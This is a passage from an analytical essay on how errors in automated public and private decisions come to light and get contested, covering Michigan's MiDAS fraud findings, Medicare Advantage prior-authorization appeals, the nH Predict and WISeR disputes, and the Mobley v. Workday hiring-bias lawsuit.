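### How the errors came to light

The agency's own staff warned it about the system. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director who worked on the agency's policies, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud, but that nobody acted on his advice. Other employees later told the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. She had the automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015.

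By then the criticism was public. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) described an appeal hearing that its reporter attended in July 2015 with the lawyer David Blanchard and a client. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) featured Steve Gray, a law professor who helped claimants and who, according to Bridge Michigan, became the agency's director in 2019. The appeals may have had more effect through these advocates than through the rulings, because a lawyer or adviser attended many hearings and repeatedly saw the agency lose. Deb Fragel, an advocate who attended many of them, told FOX 17 that she and others had been warning the agency all along.

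Managers could also see that appeals were rising. The backlog of cases of all kinds waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Government Technology reported that agency records showed officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions.

The state audits, which came after the shutdown, measured the problem and added pressure but did not discover it. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told Moffet-Massey that a computer could not make the final decision on fraud. She disagreed, and in November the department formally found that the agency had broken federal rules. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (April 2016) covered another report, in which the Auditor General called on the agency to explain its accusations better.

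A federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, then helped secure a wider review. The state settled in early 2017 and agreed to suspend collection and review the fraud findings. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) presents the agreement as confirming reforms already under way. Congressman Sander Levin had also called for a full review after the partial one found so many errors.

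### Citron on notice and hearings

Five years before MiDAS started, the law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation defeats the American right to due process. That right normally requires the government to give people notice of its reasons, and a fair chance to answer them, before it takes their property. Citron pointed out that some automated systems gave no notice and others gave notices without reasons. People who don't know the case against them can't prepare a reply, and some never ask for a hearing.

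She expected hearings to fail as well, because of automation bias. A hearing officer who presumes that the computer is right will discount the claimant's evidence. Courts disqualify officers with a personal interest in a case, but not those who trust computers too much. An expert who explained the program could correct this bias. But courts weigh the cost of extra procedures against their benefit, and an expert would cost too much to justify in a case over one person's food stamps or medical benefits.

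Citron thought this calculation was wrong for software, because once an expert has found a fault and a programmer has corrected it, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. Paying an expert $50,000 to examine a program would be absurd for a single dispute over $5,000, but if the examination prevented 44,000 wrong decisions, it would cost little more than a dollar for each.

The Michigan record strongly supports her argument about notice but not her fear about hearings. Judges upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings, and they would have upheld far more if they had trusted it. They probably did not need to understand the program, because they could ask the agency for evidence that the claimant had meant to deceive, and MiDAS had never checked for any. The hearings corrected errors quite well for the few claimants who reached them.

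Citron's point about costs holds for future decisions, which the agency could change by switching off a function. Past decisions were more expensive to correct because the state had to go through the files case by case to determine whether each person had intended fraud. It finished two years after the shutdown. An expert might also have told the agency little it didn't know, since it had written the rules and its own lawyer had objected to them, but claimants would have learned much more. Citron also proposed that agencies investigate the quality of their own decisions rather than leave this to the people affected, and Michigan's review did so belatedly.

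### The lawsuits and how long redress took

The state said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million to people after reversing the fraud findings against them. Compensation for the harm took much longer. Bauserman started a class action in September 2015, and the courts spent almost seven years deciding whether it could go ahead.

The agency argued that the claims were too late, and in 2017 an appeal court agreed. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit ran from when the agency took someone's property, not from its earlier notice. Bauserman and Broe had filed in time, but a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had not. In July 2022 the court ruled, by four votes to three, that people could claim money from the state for a breach of its constitution.

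The state agreed to pay $20 million that October (State of Michigan, 2022), and a judge approved the settlement on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). That was more than eight years after the lawsuit began and nine after Bauserman's first notice. About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan, or roughly one for every 14 findings the state had reversed. Many others had lost no money, but the time limit also excluded people. The judge congratulated the lawyers on getting full compensation for those they had been able to represent, given the limits set by the Supreme Court (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024).

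Michigan had meanwhile banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies flagged by a computer. The law did not settle whether the agency could collect money from someone who was still contesting a decision, as it had from Bauserman. More than 23,000 people later joined another class action, saying the agency had told them to repay pandemic benefits before it dealt with their protests or appeals. The average award in the preliminary settlement was just over $1,400, according to the State of Michigan's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025).

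## Health insurance: few appeals, most of them successful

Michigan reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and learned how many it could defend. American health insurers refuse far more requests every year. Insurers that run Medicare plans must report how many refusals people appeal and how often those appeals succeed, but nobody regularly checks the refusals that patients accept. The share of denials that are wrong could therefore be anywhere from about one in ten to nearly all, and the reported figures don't show which denials involved software.

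Health insurance also differs from the earlier cases in who notices errors. A doctor's office usually sends the request and handles the response, so someone with medical training and the patient's records can spot a mistake and appeal.

### Asking the insurer first

*Prior authorization* is a requirement that the insurer approve a treatment in advance. Without approval, the patient may have to pay for it. The doctor's office submits a request with medical records. The insurer approves it, refuses it or approves part of it, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Insurers use the process to avoid paying for unnecessary care.

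Medicare is the US federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In Medicare Advantage, its privately run version, about 99% of members need prior authorisation for at least some services. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has required it for only a short list of services.

Some software approves requests that clearly meet the criteria and leaves the rest to staff. Other software predicts how much care a patient will need, and a reviewer may give that prediction more weight than the patient's own doctor would. According to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, 84% of commercial insurers in a survey released in 2025 used AI tools, though insurers have consistently said they don't use AI to deny prior authorization requests.

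After a denial in Medicare Advantage, the patient or the doctor can appeal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

### What the appeal figures can prove

The main figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed data that insurers had reported to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. In 2024, insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and 80.7% of those appeals (about 380,000) were at least partly successful. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so denials.

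Suppose that every successful appeal involved a wrong denial and every failed one a correct denial. Then:

share of denials that were wrong = 0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × u

The unknown, u, is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If none of them were, the total is 9.3%. If all of them were, it is 97.8%. (These are shares of denials. Wrong denials would make up between 0.7% and 7.5% of all decisions, and any wrong approvals would come on top.)

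Narrowing the range takes an assumption about u or evidence from outside the appeals. The table shows what several values would imply for 2024.

| Assumption about unappealed denials | Share of them wrong (u) | Share of all denials wrong | Wrong denials | Share of wrong denials appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None were wrong | 0% | 9.3% | 0.4 million | 100% |
| Enough were wrong to bring the total to 13% | 4% | 13% | 0.5 million | 71% |
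| Half as likely to be wrong as appealed denials | 40% | 45% | 1.8 million | 21% |
| As likely to be wrong as appealed denials | 80.7% | 80.7% | 3.3 million | 11.5% |
| All were wrong | 100% | 97.8% | 4.0 million | 9.5% |

The most natural assumption is that unappealed denials are no more likely to be wrong than appealed ones, which lowers the maximum to 80.7%. Appeals take time, so doctors' offices have good reason to choose the cases they expect to win. The assumption also fits the results in Michigan, where the state reversed 70% of the unappealed fraud findings and judges declined to uphold 92% of the appealed ones.

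As with YouTube's disputes, the same published rates fit very different numbers of errors, depending on how much more likely people are to appeal wrong denials than correct ones. Out of 1,000 denials, 200 could be wrong if people appealed 46% of the wrong ones and 3% of the correct ones, or 800 could be wrong if they appealed 12% of the wrong ones and 11% of the correct ones.

People with strong cases may not always be more likely to appeal. The patients who most need a treatment may be too ill to appeal, or may have to accept a different one immediately. If so, the share of wrong denials could exceed 80.7%.

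The 13% in the table is the share of denied prior authorization requests that insurers should have granted, according to a federal investigation published in 2022 and reported in Kiowa County Press' *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*. Checking the denials directly narrows the range far more than any assumption about who appeals. But combining the 13% with the 2024 appeal figures implies that people appealed 71% of all wrong denials, which is oddly high compared with roughly one in ten in Michigan.

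Conditions may have changed since the investigation, but a likelier explanation is that many successful appeals do not involve what the investigators would count as a wrong denial. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, in which case the insurer was entitled to refuse at first and approve afterwards. If only half of the successful appeals exposed a wrong denial, people appealed about 36% of wrong denials, and the minimum share of all denials that were wrong falls from 9.3% to 4.6%. Insurers can also wrongly reject an appeal, which would raise that minimum again.

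These rates vary widely among insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of denials by CVS Health but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals. Kaiser reversed 51% of its appealed denials, the lowest share of any large insurer. Because the other 98.4% were not appealed, the share of all Kaiser denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.2%.

### The figures for 2025

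Newer data give a lower success rate for appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), published in August, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. KFF had to use a different source for these figures, so the lower rate does not show that insurers became stricter or that appeals became weaker.

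- The 2025 figures cover six large insurers with 69% of all members, while those for 2024 cover the whole market.
- The 12% and 67% leave out urgent requests, for which the denial rate was 10%.
- Official guidance tells insurers to combine all levels of appeal, including outside review. The 2024 figures count only appeals to the insurer.
- KFF weighted the 2025 rates by each insurer's membership, because insurers did not have to publish how many requests they received.

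The weighting alone can noticeably change the average denial rate. In 2024, UnitedHealth Group received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If the two had the same number of members, they would have denied 6.4% of all requests combined, but the average of their rates weighted by membership would be 8.5%.

Insurers also didn't have to publish the number of appeals for 2025. Without an appeal rate, a 67% success rate doesn't give a useful minimum for the share of denials that were wrong, because it could mean two wins in three appeals or 200,000 in 300,000.

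The same reports show that the overturn rate depends on the appeal procedure as well as on the denials. Insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither has Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review. The Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, has suggested that the prospect of this review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to look more carefully at appealed denials.

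### Care after a hospital stay

In 2026 the Inspector General also published figures on patients who need further care after leaving hospital. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises them. The last column of the table applies the calculation from the 2024 data.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals successful | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
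|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

People appealed these denials at a higher rate than the 11.5% average, probably because so much depends on them. A stay in a long-term care hospital costs Medicare about $43,000 on average, and the patients often have several serious conditions. Initial denials delayed care by an average of five or six days.

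Nursing facility denials had the lowest appeal rate and by far the highest success rate. This could be because doctors appealed only the clearest cases, or because most of these denials were wrong. Traditional Medicare had a similar pattern in 2022. Patients and providers appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals, whereas they appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9%. Kaiser is an exception, with few appeals and a low success rate.

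KFF offers two explanations for the 95%. Insurers may routinely refuse nursing care that patients are entitled to. Or they may expect few appeals and prefer to give in when a patient does appeal, because losing before the independent reviewer lowers the plan's official quality rating. In the second case, an insurer reverses some denials without deciding that they were wrong, much as rightsholders on YouTube let claims expire. But some patients whose denials were among the 82% never appealed would presumably have got their care if they had appealed.

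### Has AI changed anything?

The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while insurers were adopting more AI. The success rate of appeals stayed above 80% throughout. The rise is only weak evidence against the fear that people accept automated denials more readily, because the data do not separate algorithmic denials from human ones. The overall rate could have risen even if people became less willing to appeal automated denials, as long as they became more willing to appeal human ones.

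The rise has several possible causes. Insurers may have made more mistakes, as critics of AI suspect. Publicity about denials may have encouraged doctors to appeal, and some now have AI to help them write the letters. The success rate did not fall, which suggests that the extra appeals were not mostly unfounded, but insurers may also have become quicker to concede.

Traditional Medicare isn't a clean comparison either. Patients and providers appealed 6.4% of its denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals, a far lower success rate than in Medicare Advantage. But traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for only a short list of services, including ambulance rides and operations that are often cosmetic, so the difference may have little to do with how each programme makes decisions.

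A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Researchers could then compare denials made with and without the technology, although the plans would probably still send easy requests to the software and difficult ones to staff. Researchers would also need appeals and their outcomes reported separately for each group.

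### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known claim about appeals against an algorithm comes from a lawsuit that has not gone to trial. In November 2023, families of elderly patients sued UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over a tool called nH Predict. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes how the tool predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to stop paying for nursing care, and that it disciplined employees who did not follow them.

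They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, and that the company kept using it because it knew only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. Neither number measures nH Predict. The 0.2% comes from a KFF study of plans on the insurance marketplaces, which mostly cover people under 65. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 7.5% of prior authorization denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024.

The plaintiffs allege the 90% figure "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but have not yet proved. The figure refers to the share of denials reversed on appeal, as Potter (2026) explained in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* when posts presenting the case as new spread online in September. If 0.2% of denials were appealed and 90% of those were reversed, the share of all denials that were wrong could still be anywhere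 from 0.18% to 99.98%, so even correct figures would prove very little about the tool.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations, and the company told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use nH Predict for coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" and gives the company's account of how it decides coverage. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot establish that the care is necessary, they pass the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's records and decides.

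Both accounts could be partly true. A physician may sign every denial and still rely heavily on a predicted discharge date, especially if the coordinator who referred the case had a target to meet. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. Potter also describes a separate case against the insurer Cigna, in which plaintiffs allege that doctors signed denials in batches at about one a second. Requiring a human to decide does little if the human has only a second to do it. Cigna is contesting the case.

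The alleged secrecy matters to patients as much as the tool's accuracy. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth rarely if ever shared the tool's reports with patients or their doctors, and refused requests for them on the grounds that the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth also denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, a family would know that payment had stopped, and might well think the decision was wrong, but could not tell that a prediction had influenced it.

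Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its answer to the complaint, the company states that people submitted appeals on his behalf and admits that it did not cover the care after its denial. His family had noticed a possible error and contested it without success, so his case does not illustrate a failure to appeal.

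The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has thrown out most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court's *Order* (2026) on evidence required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. The company does not have to hand over the source code. Patients who appeal a denial have no comparable way to get such records.

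The same order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase warrants scrutiny, but the software may not be the cause, because the company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time. The court also accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals, the two settings where the Inspector General found that insurers deny more than half of all requests.

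No court has decided whether the tool determined anyone's coverage. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected patients, and lists December 2027 as the expected trial-ready date.

### WISeR: the trial in traditional Medicare

In January 2026, CMS began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain, surgery for spinal fractures and skin substitutes for wounds, which CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse. Six technology companies review the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial. Jeremy Friese, the head of Humata Health, which handles requests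 in Oklahoma, said that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval.

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. This safeguard works only if people appeal. In traditional Medicare in 2022, 6.4% of denials were appealed and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, a company would lose its payment on fewer than two denials in every hundred. CMS also cuts the pay of companies with low quality scores, but by only 5 to 10%, according to records that EFF obtained by suing the agency.

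Doctors and their staff soon reported specific mistakes. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, said reviewers refused a patient's spinal procedure because of numbness, even though he had documented four times that the patient had none. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection and received a denial about the middle of the back. Jennifer Valle, who handles authorizations for a radiology practice in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that reviewers asked for images already in the file.

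The doctors suspected that AI had garbled or invented information. This is plausible, but a human reviewer can also misread a file, and nobody has published the records that would show what happened. Friese said he had not heard of any such AI errors. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes some of the delays to an unfinished website in Ohio and a billing mismatch in Arizona. A patient whose injection comes weeks late is harmed whatever the cause, but fixing a website will not help if the software misreads medical records.

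Complaints reached CMS quickly. On 17 March, it told Virtix Health, the company assigned to Washington State, that it had received several complaints from providers. According to Hanson, CMS also objected that some decision letters were blank or unfinished, and questioned whether the company's pattern of denials followed its guidance. CMS had earlier told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, that it might lack adequate ways to handle providers' complaints. It also threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer, in Ohio. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems, which it said had not affected the clinical reviews.

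This was much faster than Robodebt, where warnings circulated for years. But most of these failures were easy to see. A missing letter or a website that is down is obvious to everyone who needs it, and regional Medicare contractors were also sending CMS regular status reports. Wrong denials are harder to count. The records EFF obtained show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved, but not how many of those denials were mistakes.

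### Can we compare the trial with other states?

The other 44 states are a useful comparison for some purposes. If the number of back injections falls in the six states but not elsewhere, WISeR is a likely cause, provided the two groups of states had similar trends before. Researchers could compare spending and patients' later hospital visits in the same way.

The comparison can't show whether AI makes more mistakes than people, or whether patients and doctors contest its mistakes less often. In other states, doctors don't need advance approval for most of these services, so there are no human denials to compare with the automated ones. KFF Health News reports that doctors and patients are filing more appeals under WISeR, but giving Medicare a new chance to refuse requests will lead to appeals even if the reviewers are always right.

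Nerve stimulators might allow a closer comparison. WISeR covers some of these implants, and Medicare already requires prior authorization nationwide for some spinal stimulators in hospital outpatient departments. But the regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews and, unlike the WISeR companies, get no share of the savings. If the contractors denied fewer requests, the reason could be the software or the pay. In a fairer test, clinicians would review a random sample of WISeR requests again without seeing the software's recommendations.

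Comparing the six states with each other has a similar problem, because the effects of each company's software can't be separated from those of its staff and the local doctors. Ohio also started differently, because about a month before the launch Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request until its system was fully working.

The WISeR trial may not last long enough for a good evaluation. It is due to run until the end of 2031, but in June a House committee approved a bill that would cut off its funding. The bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December 2026.

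### Doctors who contest for their patients

The patients in the WISeR reports mostly noticed delays. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, learned when he arrived at his clinic that he now needed approval for his regular injection, and he spent ten hours on the road over two trips. Webb had written his patient's notes, so he could see that a denial contradicted them. Doctors also handle many requests, so they can recognise a pattern that a single patient would take for bad luck.

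Doctors also have more reason to persist, because a denial can deprive the practice of its fee as well as the patient of the treatment. Jerry Sobel, a pain specialist near Phoenix, said in May that Medicare had not paid him for nine injections. This financial interest helps expose errors, but it also gives doctors a reason to contest correct denials, and CMS started the trial because it believes that some doctors provide unnecessary care. Doctors' complaints are therefore more useful for finding possible errors than for estimating how often errors occur.

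KFF's figures do not separate patients' appeals from doctors' appeals, so the 11.5% appeal rate in Medicare Advantage includes whatever help doctors gave. Even with a professional involved in most requests, nearly nine in ten denials went unchallenged. Instead of appealing, a busy practice may choose a different treatment or send a new request with the missing document, which solves the patient's problem but does not count as an appeal.

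Doctors can also report problems without appealing. In March 2026, providers in Ohio used a feedback form to describe patients calling their offices in tears while waiting for pain treatment. The public learned of these complaints only because EFF sued for them. Hospitals in Washington gave figures to a state association, and Senator Cantwell's office published data from the University of Washington's medical system showing that decisions took 15 to 20 days.

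It is less clear what CMS does with such reports. When KFF Health News asked about the suspected AI errors, Abe Sutton, the official in charge of the trial, replied that the agency would use feedback "to help providers better understand WISeR processes". Explaining the process would help doctors who had misunderstood it, but it would not address Webb's complaint that the reviewers had got his patient's symptoms wrong.

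Doctors are also unlikely to report mistakes in their favour. If doctors in Ohio requested unnecessary procedures while Innovaccer was approving every request, they got paid and their patients got what they had asked for. The trial is meant to catch such procedures, and CMS would have to check approvals itself to find them.

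## Job applications: rejections that give no sign of error

A rejected job applicant has almost nothing to check the decision against, unlike a doctor, who can compare an insurer's refusal with the patient's file. She gets a short email without reasons, or no reply at all, and cannot see who else applied. Often she does not know whether a person or a program turned her down.

Rejection is also the usual outcome, so a single rejection is very weak evidence of a mistake. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures from a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through it and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications.

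Even a long run of rejections proves little. In an invented example, an older applicant has a 4% chance of an offer each time she applies, and a biased tool cuts this to 2%. After 100 applications she can expect two offers instead of four, a difference that luck could easily produce. She would get no offers at all about 13% of the time with the biased tool and 2% of the time without it, so among millions of job seekers, many would be rejected 100 times in a row without any bias. The bias becomes obvious only when someone compares large groups, such as 10,000 applications from older people that led to 200 offers and 10,000 from similar younger people that led to 400.

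### Human recruiters don't explain themselves either

Most of this applies to human decisions too. Recruiters seldom give reasons, and applicants have never been able to see the competing résumés. An employer eventually notices if it has hired someone unsuitable, but not if it has rejected a good candidate, who goes to work elsewhere. Employers do know that such mistakes happen. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in which 88% agreed that qualified candidates get screened out because their résumés don't exactly match the job description.

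Software changes the clues that point to an error. An interviewer may make a revealing remark about someone's age, which can't happen if a program rejects the applicant before any interview. But a program may reject people implausibly fast, and it can leave a stored score that lawyers can later demand. It also applies the same criteria every time, which makes it easier to test.

An applicant reportedly applied twice to iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out older people, using different birth dates, and got an interview only as the younger candidate. If nothing else in the application changed, the birth date is the obvious explanation. The same test would reveal less about human recruiters, because a different person might have read the second application, or the same person might have been in a better mood.

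Few applicants are likely to try this, because they would have to suspect a particular detail and be willing to lie about it to an employer they want to work for. Changing the birth date also wouldn't expose a tool that infers age from a graduation year. No one can tell from one pair of applications how many people a rule has affected. To find that out, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, needed iTutorGroup's data on many applicants.

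### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had no such test. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) recounts two of these applications. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract work he was already doing there. He sent the other, to the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

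According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021 and sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023. Workday answered that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to reject.

The case therefore depends on whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Federal law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be such an agent if its customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She imagined a supplier that secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and apparently nobody would be unless the supplier was liable as their agent.

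She rejected the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate, but let Mobley go ahead with a claim of *disparate impact*, which concerns practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Lin accepted the night-time rejections as a plausible sign of automation. Their timing is weaker evidence of a bad decision, since an employer can set a simple rule that instantly rejects anyone without a required licence. At this stage the court had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

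In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary permission for a *collective action*, a lawsuit that other people can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. Four other people had already come forward, each with hundreds of applications and almost no success. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) deals with three main objections from Workday:

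- Employers choose which AI features to use. Lin replied that the collective includes only people whose applications went through those features, and that the shared AI system counts as a "unified policy".
- Applicants have different qualifications and rejection rates. Lin held that the main question, whether the system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage, has one answer for everybody.
- Employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through Workday in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin saw no reason to withhold notice because a company stood accused of discriminating against many people.

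The ruling also lets people join the case without showing that they would have got the job, which is the hardest thing for an applicant to prove. They don't have to show this because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. They may need to show more to win damages.

### The position in late 2026

Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the case, according to Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026), one of the law firms bringing it. More than 15,000 joined. Workday had argued in January that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts take the same view. The California court had ruled in 2017 that the law does protect them, and the age claim was still proceeding in November.

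Other rulings have changed the case only in minor ways. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, employment law commentator Heather Bussing summed up the effect of the 6 March order as "not much, carry on". In June the court allowed claims under California law, even from people who lived and applied elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the screening tools in California. It also let one plaintiff argue that the software could infer illness from gaps in employment. It dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, as lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

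In September, the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action as well, covering race, sex, age and disability. Members of a class usually don't have to sign up. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

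### One tool and many employers

Mobley's experience suggests that a shared tool can help people notice a pattern. He applied to many companies, and each time he had to create an account on the same platform. If 100 employers had each used their own system, he would have had 100 unconnected rejections. A shared tool might also make individual complaints rarer, because the applicant deals with the employer and never with the supplier.

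Applicants can see that an employer collects applications through Workday, but not whether it has switched on Workday's AI. According to Workday's November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs described applying to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. They reported the same outcomes from both groups, rejection or silence.

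Workday offers this as a defence, but it is a weak one. Most applications fail anyway, so two groups of employers can both produce plenty of rejections while one of them rejects older people far more often. The comparison does suggest that applicants can't tell from a rejection whether AI had any part in it. If Workday's count is right, anyone who blamed its AI for all of these rejections was wrong about more than four employers in five.

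The shared tool made it easier to start a group case. Lin treated it as one policy, and thousands of people joined. Similarly, RAND's respondents said they would be more willing to join a class action against an algorithm. The case may still be hard to win. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them for itself. If the court agrees, there may be no single policy to challenge.

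The plaintiffs also need to compare older applicants with younger ones. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not record it, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. If the records contain neither age nor anything that could stand in for it, Workday could not have used them to check for age bias either.

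Applicants also have less help from the federal government than they did when the case began. The EEOC supported Mobley's argument that Workday could be liable. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement work. Applicants don't need that theory to challenge a rule that openly rejects people over a certain age, as in the iTutorGroup case, but they usually need it to challenge a tool that scores older people lower for less obvious reasons. Private lawsuits are now the main way to challenge such a tool under federal law.

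### What auditors found in New York

New York City received very few complaints under Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software and notice to candidates. The State Comptroller's audit found that the city's faulty hotline was one likely reason. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) dates the audit to December 2025.

A better hotline would not have solved the whole problem, because an applicant can complain about a missing audit only if she knows that the employer uses a tool covered by the law. She is supposed to learn this from the notice, so an employer that illegally sends no notice also keeps her from discovering the violation. Complaints will therefore tend to come from applicants to companies that at least partly comply.

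The Comptroller's staff looked for problems without waiting for complaints, and found at least 17 potential problems where the city's department had found one. The department had also gone out and looked, which suggests that audits, like complaints, can miss problems. Checking cases directly avoids the selection effect in complaints, but the result still depends on how carefully someone checks.

Employers have a financial reason to comply, since the penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills. The law gives rejected applicants little help. As Wang and colleagues point out, the notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one.

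### Why an explanation rarely proves an error

Even if the employer tells an applicant how its software reached the decision, she still has to show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual kinds of explanation can't show this, and they set out what could.

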